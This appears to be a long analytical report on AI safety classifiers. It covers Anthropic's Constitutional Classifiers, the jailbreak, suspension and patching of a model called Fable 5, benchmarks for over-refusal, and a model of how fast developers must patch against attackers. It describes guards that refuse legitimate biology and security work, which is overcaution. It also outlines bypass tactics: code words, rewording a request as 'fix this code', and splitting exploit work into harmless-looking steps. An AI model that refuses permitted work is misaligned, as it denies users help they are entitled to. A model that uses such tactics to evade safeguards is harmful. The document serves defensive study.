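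A public test soon showed that people could find attacks that automated testing had missed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not update the guards during the test, so the attackers had an easier task than they would against a company that was patching.

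### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through a long block of code, so the input guard did not detect it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", which the output guard could not interpret without access to the question.

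The researchers fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It missed fewer of the attacks but needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, so that the exchange classifier had to read only the exchanges that the first one flagged as suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's activations, which adds almost no computation because the model computes them anyway. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

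When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it checked. Those exchanges would have been refused unnecessarily if the probe had blocked them by itself.

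The table compares the study's four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
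| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers now require less extra computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The same page describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of only 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on production traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the real reduction may be closer to a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

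Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, though they did find one serious vulnerability after 30 hours. This is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to measure a rate reliably. If the final version were no more robust than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The paid red-teamers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

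### How researchers measure over-refusal

A refusal rate on real traffic includes both mistaken and correct refusals, since some blocked requests are attacks. Researchers isolate the mistakes by using prompts that sound dangerous but are safe.

XSTest has 250 such prompts, written by hand, and OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that XSTest identified overreliance on particular words as a main cause of false refusals. Researchers usually have another language model classify each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that received either kind of refusal, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026).

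These tests are becoming less useful for comparing new models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models had near-perfect scores on the classic collections. A model can learn to answer harmless questions about "killing" a computer process and still refuse a virologist's routine question.

Safe prompts by themselves also can't show whether a model is good at telling safe requests from dangerous ones, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set asks for help with the same protein design task but changes the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. They score each model with Youden's J:

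J = share of highest-risk prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is the share of the highest-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of the highest-risk prompts and 90% of the benign ones has a J of 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 10% has a J of 0.70. Models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the highest-risk prompts. This looks like the effect of a stricter threshold that made the model refuse more benign prompts.

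J counts every refusal of a highest-risk prompt as correct, although Weidener and colleagues gave these prompts a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which might be the first step towards an antidote. J also weights the two error rates equally, however rare attacks are, so the guard in the earlier example has an almost perfect J of 0.989 even though it blocks 100 harmless requests for each attack it stops.

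Half of the 18 leading models in the study also gave hedged, incomplete help with many of the highest-risk prompts. A test that counts only refusals would miss these answers, even though they may leave out the part the user needed.

### Who gets refused

A low average refusal rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. If professional virology makes up one request in a thousand, a guard could block half of those requests and raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

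Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this with their chemical weapons guard. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic but by 3.4 points on WildChat conversations about chemistry. It also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% of those in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. Users who knew more chemistry apparently asked questions that more closely resembled the forbidden ones. Larger guards made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the problem may shrink somewhat as guards improve.

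Computer security is harder still, because defenders need to discuss the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional hackers. Models refused or watered down their help with 12.2% of all prompts, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

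Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% from students who didn't. When the researchers removed the explanations from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the explanations themselves caused most of the difference, though people may also be more likely to give reasons when they ask for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

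If that is right, a patch can harm people who have nothing to do with the attack. Training a model or guard on jailbreaks that falsely claim authority makes it more likely to reject requests in which the claim is true. Sangfor's guard had the same problem with harmless role-play until the company trained it on examples of it. The competition figures come from models released in 2024 and measure refusals by the models themselves, so a modern system with a separate guard may behave differently.

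Recent experience with Fable 5 suggests that guards still block harmless requests. At launch, its guard blocked almost all biology requests, and SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes complaints from security researchers that the model blocked harmless tasks. The patch that followed in June added more false alarms in routine coding. Since the August update, people can ask the model about lab results and symptoms, but it still passes much of virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic tells users on a support page to expect this often in cybersecurity.

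Developers can relax safeguards for people whose profession they have checked. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards. This probably doesn't help a student or an amateur with an equally innocent question.

### A wrong label and a refused request

Vision researchers measure the harm to ordinary users as a loss of clean accuracy. For example, the penalty that Dai and colleagues added to a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its clean accuracy by nearly two percentage points before any updates. This figure isn't directly comparable to a guard's 0.05% refusal rate, because a wrong label and a refusal affect the user differently.

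A refusal is usually a milder error than a misclassified image, because the user knows about it and can rephrase the request or look elsewhere. When a classifier mislabels a stop sign, it gives no warning, and a car may act on the wrong answer. Refusals are more serious when the user needs an answer urgently or is another program. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline can end the whole job. If each of 100 independent steps has a 0.05% chance of refusal, about 5% of jobs would fail.

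Instead of refusing a request that a guard flags, developers can pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If the weaker model's answer is 90% as useful, diverting 100 harmless requests harms users about as much as refusing ten. That makes a cautious threshold much easier to justify. But people who need the stronger model's expertise lose the most, and their requests are also the most likely to be flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that every ProgramBench task given to Fable 5 was passed to the weaker model, so the benchmark effectively measured that model.

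Users also need to know when this happens. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing leading language models, without telling users. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would show users when it switched models. Much like a wrong label, a hidden downgrade leaves the user with a worse answer and no reason to doubt it.

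## What has happened when AI companies patched models already in use?

Anthropic patched Claude Fable 5, a leading language model, after its release, and the public record of those changes is unusually detailed. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic blocked a newly reported jailbreak, then spent months reducing false alarms from the model's safeguards. The people involved disagreed about whether the first patch was needed.

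### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with guard classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

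Testers already knew that the safeguards were imperfect. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the hacker published answers on subjects such as explosives and computer security. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the guards, which run separately.

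Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, made the finding that led to the suspension. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

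Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought it up on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. An export control order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

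Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) decided its changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more changes. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

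Anthropic spent at most about three weeks on the patch, including the government's tests and the negotiations, since the patched version went live 22 days after Fable 5's release. The 19-day suspension does not measure how long the patch took, because Anthropic withdrew the models in response to the government's order and could not restore them until the government lifted it, even if the classifier was ready earlier.

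Attackers had much less time than that to use the technique on Fable 5, because the model was withdrawn on the evening of June 12, little more than three days after release. The withdrawal also cut off every legitimate user.

### How serious was the bypass?

The administration saw the jailbreak as a way for users of the public model to reach the full hacking ability of Mythos. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argued that if a bypass lets people operate a cyberweapon, it is hard to call it anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In the letter imposing the controls, which Reuters saw and Dawn reported on, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

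Sacks also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that it had revealed only minor, already known flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

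Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass at all. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so she argued that trying to block the behaviour would only make the model worse at defence. She has considerable experience of the subject and helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work from an international agreement on export controls. However, Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their support is better evidence of how much defenders value such models than of what the Amazon researchers had found.

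Anthropic's tests show that Fable 5 gave the researchers little they could not have obtained elsewhere, but not what the same request would achieve on harder code. Kahn points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate flaws. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which can test whether a guard reacts but may not be hard enough to show the model's full ability. A better test of the administration's fear would use code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

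### What the new classifier blocks

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When an attempt gets through, the company expects any information the model provides to be too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures how well the classifier blocks one technique, not other jailbreaks or modified forms of the same one. An attacker might describe the repair differently or spread it over several conversations. With Peng and colleagues' best guard, the share of attacks that still worked was 16 times as high for unseen variants as for familiar versions. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic's classifier compares, because the company published no result for variants and didn't say how many attempts the 99% was based on.

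Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, but the agencies had rejected an earlier set of changes, so their approval was probably more than a formality.

The extra false alarms in routine coding partly support Moussouris's prediction. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported them, but Anthropic did not say how many there were. Anthropic could block the reported behaviour after all, but this inconvenienced some programmers doing the kind of work she wanted to protect.

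### The safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic gave more detail about the safety margin in its guards and divided cybersecurity requests into four groups. A "dual use" request could help either an attacker or a defender.

| Group | Examples | What the guards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
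| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, though some false alarms are likely |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the last two groups that the guards block anyway. Suppose a guard scores each request's danger from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.3, while dangerous requests score at least 0.8. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 would let through a request that originally scored 0.45, which is probably harmless. The guard would still block a dangerous request, because its score would be at least 0.6. The attacker would have to lower that score by at least 0.5 in total to get the request through.

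A wide margin gives the developer time to improve its safeguards, since a small weakness does not immediately expose anything dangerous. Anthropic counts the Amazon technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, as minor weaknesses of this kind. It considers jailbreaks more serious if they unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and most serious if they unlock a whole class of such behaviours.

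The drawback is that people outside the company cannot easily tell whether a refusal is a precaution or a real barrier. Amazon's researchers saw Fable 5 refuse a task, then do much the same task when they reworded the request. That looks like a security failure whether or not the task was dangerous. With a wider margin, people will find more jailbreaks that unlock only harmless behaviour, and the developer will have to explain more often why they do not matter.

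The June patch also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's own categories. Much of what the Amazon researchers asked for belongs in the benign group, which includes fixing simple or already identified flaws. The exploit demonstration is different because Anthropic wants to block automatic exploit writing. But a classifier that stops the whole technique probably blocks some requests that the company would prefer to allow.

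### A scale for severity

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a common way to rate such findings. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). The designers intend each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four properties:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
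- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public method gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find scores zero.

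The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other jailbreaks.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores 0 on it is rated 0 overall, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without a patch, as other tools become able to do the same thing.

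On this scale, the Amazon technique would score high for discoverability, because the request was short and anyone could learn it once Moussouris had described it. The remaining dispute is about capability gain. If other models provide the same help, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the gain is zero and so is the overall rating. If the request opens up abilities that only Mythos has, as Sacks believed, the rating could be near the top. Settling the dispute would still require evidence about what Fable 5 does with harder code.

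Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to respond. In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. This promise covers only part of the window of vulnerability, because Anthropic must first detect, reproduce and rate the jailbreak. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic's June post does not set response times for less severe cases, where some delay may be sensible because a classifier built in a hurry can block a lot of legitimate work.

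The company began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days because it needs records of jailbreaks to investigate them. It acknowledges that the policy has hurt its dealings with customers. It has also promised to share new safeguards with the government so that officials can test them independently.

CNAS proposes a similar scale but separately measures depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent, which could matter for Fable 5 because the UK institute's testers needed days to extend their jailbreak from single exchanges to agent tasks.

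### Relaxing the guards

Most of the later changes to Fable's guards let more requests through, starting with biology requests. At launch, Fable 5's guards blocked almost all of these because Anthropic had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic started with a very broad classifier because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

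Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. The update reduced diverted biology requests by 85%. It came on August 7, 59 days after launch, although the model was offline for 19 of those days. Anthropic had known about the false alarms from the beginning, so even a planned correction can take a long time.

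The next change concerned cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets all users look for flaws in source code, the form of software that people write. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have their own source code, but an attacker may have only the compiled program.

Anthropic therefore now permits the kind of request that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test. Less than three months earlier, the government had forced the model offline because that refusal could be bypassed. The new policy did not immediately revive the dispute. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said on September 2 that the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had done what officials asked. The change also makes it harder to judge the June patch by later results, because Fable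 5.1 may deliberately allow requests that the earlier classifier was trained to stop.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 and was about as robust against an automated attacker. Trajectory Labs, one of three outside organisations that also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. The testers sent over 6,500 requests but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

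They reported 11 possible breaks. One turned out to be permitted work to find and repair a flaw. In the other ten, they divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as asking for a fix and then a test to confirm it. The guards blocked requests that stated the real goal. Four of the ten sessions eventually produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps.

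Anthropic expects weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the capability gain was again close to zero. But the sessions show why a better classifier cannot fully solve the problem Amazon's researchers raised. If a classifier is given only one harmless part of a job, nothing in that part justifies blocking it, and blocking all such parts would stop much ordinary programming.

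The other two organisations also found little. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both dual use. In a separate test on code with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, which the new policy allows. It did not get the model to write a working exploit.

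Fable 5.2, released on November 9, again reduced the number of blocked requests. In early tests, its guards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of the earlier ones were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Programmers probably benefited most from the update.

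Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. As with the biology update, the fall in blocks alone does not support this. The safeguards still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Organisations that need help with such work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes.

### How the patches compare

The table compares three of these changes. The times for the second and third run from the launch of Fable 5.

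| Change | Source of the problem | What Anthropic changed | Time | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber patch, July | Amazon researchers reported a bypass | Added a new classifier | At most 22 days, including government review | CAISI and the NSA |
| Biology update, August | Anthropic deliberately launched with a broad guard | Rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier | 59 days | Experts commented on the rules, and Anthropic tested the result |
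| Fable 5.1, September | Anthropic deliberately launched with a wide safety margin | Allowed flaw-finding in source code and reduced false alarms | 84 days | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |

Anthropic made the cyber patch fastest, when it could not restore the model without government approval. It took longer to correct mistakes that affected ordinary users. The difference may not reflect the company's priorities, because blocking one reported technique is a narrower task than teaching a classifier to recognise harmless biology.

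OpenAI says it took one business day to fix the agent attack that CAISI reported. A more serious case was the universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5 within six hours, which was much broader than Amazon's technique. CNAS does not say how long OpenAI took to respond to that jailbreak or whether anyone confirmed that a fix worked.

CNAS describes the June order restricting Fable 5 as the first of its kind, so the US government had not restricted GPT-5.5 in the same way. A difference in capability could justify this. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, so a full bypass of Fable 5 could have been more dangerous than one of GPT-5.5. But Amazon's researchers had not demonstrated a full bypass, and the government acted before the two sides agreed on what the technique could do.

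## Can the defender keep pace when attackers respond to each patch?

After Anthropic put its new classifier in front of Fable 5, anyone who relied on the old technique could start looking for another. Patching is a repeated game in which attackers find a way past the safeguards, the developer blocks it, and the attackers try again. Whether the developer can keep pace depends on how quickly it patches, how often attackers find something new, and whether each patch makes the next attack harder to find.

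### What each side sees

An attacker of a hosted model sees only the replies to their own prompts, but that is usually enough to notice a patch. If a jailbreak stops working, the developer has probably found it. The attacker can then change one part of the prompt at a time to learn what the new safeguard reacts to. Shen and colleagues did this with a harmless question and guessed that OpenAI was targeting the text of old jailbreaks.

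The developer sees every prompt that reaches its servers, including the failed attempts that lead up to a working attack, but not what attackers try on a model they have downloaded. It also can't tell whether an attacker who stops sending prompts has given up or is saving a working method for later.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises against partly random safeguards, which sometimes pass and sometimes block the same prompt. A developer might use them to reveal less to attackers, but they also let attackers succeed by retrying. If a random guard blocks a certain attack nine times in ten, an attacker who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once, whereas a fixed guard that blocks the attack once will block it every time. The paper also found that defences often stay just as robust without the randomness.

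### How often is every attack patched?

In a simple model, new working attacks appear at random at an average rate of λ a day, and each remains usable for an average of W days before a working patch goes live. The average number of unpatched attacks at any moment is then λW. For illustration, if one new attack appears a month and patches take 3 days, the average is (1/30) × 3 = 0.1.

The chance that no attack is open takes four steps:

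1. Take a short slice of time, ds days long, that lies s days in the past. The chance that a new attack appeared in it is λ ds.
2. That attack is still open today only if its window lasts longer than s days. The chance that the slice has left an open attack is therefore λ × P(window > s) × ds.
3. The system is secure today if none of the past slices has left an open attack. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives e to the power −λ ∫ P(window > s) ds.
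4. The integral, taken over all s, is the average window W.

The result is

chance that no attack is open = e^(−λW)

| New attacks per month | Average window | λW | Chance that none is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 days | 0.3 | 74% |
| 3 | 1 day | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 3 days | 1.0 | 37% |

A developer that faces three times as many attacks has to patch three times as fast to stay equally safe. Making attacks harder to find helps just as much as patching them sooner.

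### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently, but a new attack tool or a new model release could produce several at once. Suppose three attacks arrive together about once a month. If the developer can fix all three within 3 days, bunching helps, because the system is then secure 90% of the time instead of 74%. If staff can fix only one at a time, they will be busy for nine days in every thirty, so the system is secure only 70% of the time. The average attack also stays open for about eight days instead of three, because staff often have to fix other attacks first.

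Another assumption is that a patch ends the attack. Suppose instead that there is a probability v that attackers already have a variant that gets past each new patch. The average window then grows from W to W/(1 − v). With v = 0.5, a 3-day patch leaves the system open for 6 days on average, and the chance that no attack is open falls from 90% to 82%. With v = 0.9, that chance falls to 37%. Peng and colleagues' best guard stopped most variants written before the patch, but an attacker who can keep rewriting a prompt until one version passes will have a much higher v.

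A few private attacks can also account for most of the average window. If nine attacks in ten stay open for 3 days and the tenth, a private one, stays open for 90, the average is 11.7 days. With one new attack a month, the chance that none is open at a given time is then 68%. Private attacks account for more than three quarters of the exposure, so patching public jailbreaks faster would change little.

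The 90% figure is the chance that someone with access to every open attack fails on a random day. An attacker who can wait does much better, because at one new attack a month, the chance of a whole year without any is about six in a million. If a single opening is enough to cause a disaster, the developer needs λ, the rate of new attacks, to be close to zero, because no realistic patching speed can make up for a high rate.

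### The record for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gives little reason to expect λ to fall on its own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences recently presented at three leading machine learning conferences. The designers had already tried to test their defences against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works, but Tramèr and his colleagues still got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, so they studied each one and designed an attack to suit it. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each needs careful tuning.

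This was only one round of attack and defense, since the defenders had published their designs and did not get to patch them. It shows how well an attacker does by moving last, but not what would have happened after several patches. Each attack also took expert work, which would limit how often new ones appear.

Testing then improved more than defences did. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the guidelines from the 2020 study raised the standard for new defences, and far fewer weak ones attracted attention. Adversarial training was one of the few methods to keep any advantage under such attacks, and even it performed poorly. Later tests by Croce and colleagues also found all nine defences weaker than their designers had reported. The designers of CAD hoped that a classifier might eventually need no more patches, but they tested this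 only with attackers who did not know about the defence.

Defences for language models have fared similarly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Why nobody can count the attacks

For language models, λ is hard even to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Position*, their 2025 paper on attacks against language models. The field has no equivalent of the perturbation limits used for images, so it has no accepted standard for what makes a jailbreak valid or new. For instance, a prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness. One team could therefore count ten attacks in a month's findings where another counts one attack with nine variants.

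Counting successful attacks is also hard. Many of the language models that researchers use as judges count any response other than a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. Judges can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer's output filter works much like the judge, it will block almost everything the judge would classify as harmful, so the defence will score nearly perfectly even if both miss the same dangerous answers.

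Companies change their models without announcing it, which makes patches harder to track. This may help a developer against attackers, who learn less about each patch. But an outside researcher whose jailbreak stops working can't easily tell whether the company has fixed the weakness, added a narrow filter or replaced the whole model.

When Rando and colleagues first wrote, it was also hard to search for attacks on language models automatically. Gradients are much less useful for text than for images because text is made of separate words, and people still wrote the strongest jailbreaks. That has begun to change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

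Rando and colleagues titled the 2026 version of their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that people can split a harmful request into harmless questions, as the outside testers of Fable 5.1 did with their exploits. This is their answer to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, while an image classifier has to give the right answer in every context. They accept that newer models may be better at resisting the average attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst one.

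That title is too pessimistic if progress includes making attacks take more time and money. Between 2023 and 2026, there was very little change in whether an expert could eventually break a system, but the time and money required have risen a great deal for some systems, and λ depends on both.

### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

If attackers spend H hours a month searching, and a working jailbreak takes T hours to find, then

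λ = H / T

The best public evidence on T comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, searching each for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than 7 hours on the later one, which required a new method. With 70 hours of searching a month, a change of that size would reduce λ from 420 to about 10.

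Two systems are too few to establish a trend, though, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours to break. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

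The improvement came mostly from companies' investment in safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack in a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so developers can't count on a smarter model to lower λ. A smarter model may even raise λ if it can read a language or code that a weaker guard can't.

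The steep rise in the institute's jailbreak times did not continue in 2026. GPT-5.5 took it six hours, slightly less than the earlier seven, and its first jailbreak of Fable 5 also took only hours. These tests may have covered different subjects, and the testers had better tools by then, so a similar time could still mean stronger safeguards. CNAS thinks the new generation of attacks has made jailbreaks easier to find again. Davies had predicted something similar in December 2025. In his two years of testing, his team had responded to every advance by defenders by developing more sophisticated attacks.

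Less expert attackers have found it harder. According to SC Media, a public bug bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. The institute's results show that a few specialists can do in hours what this larger group could not, which suggests that λ depends heavily on who is searching.

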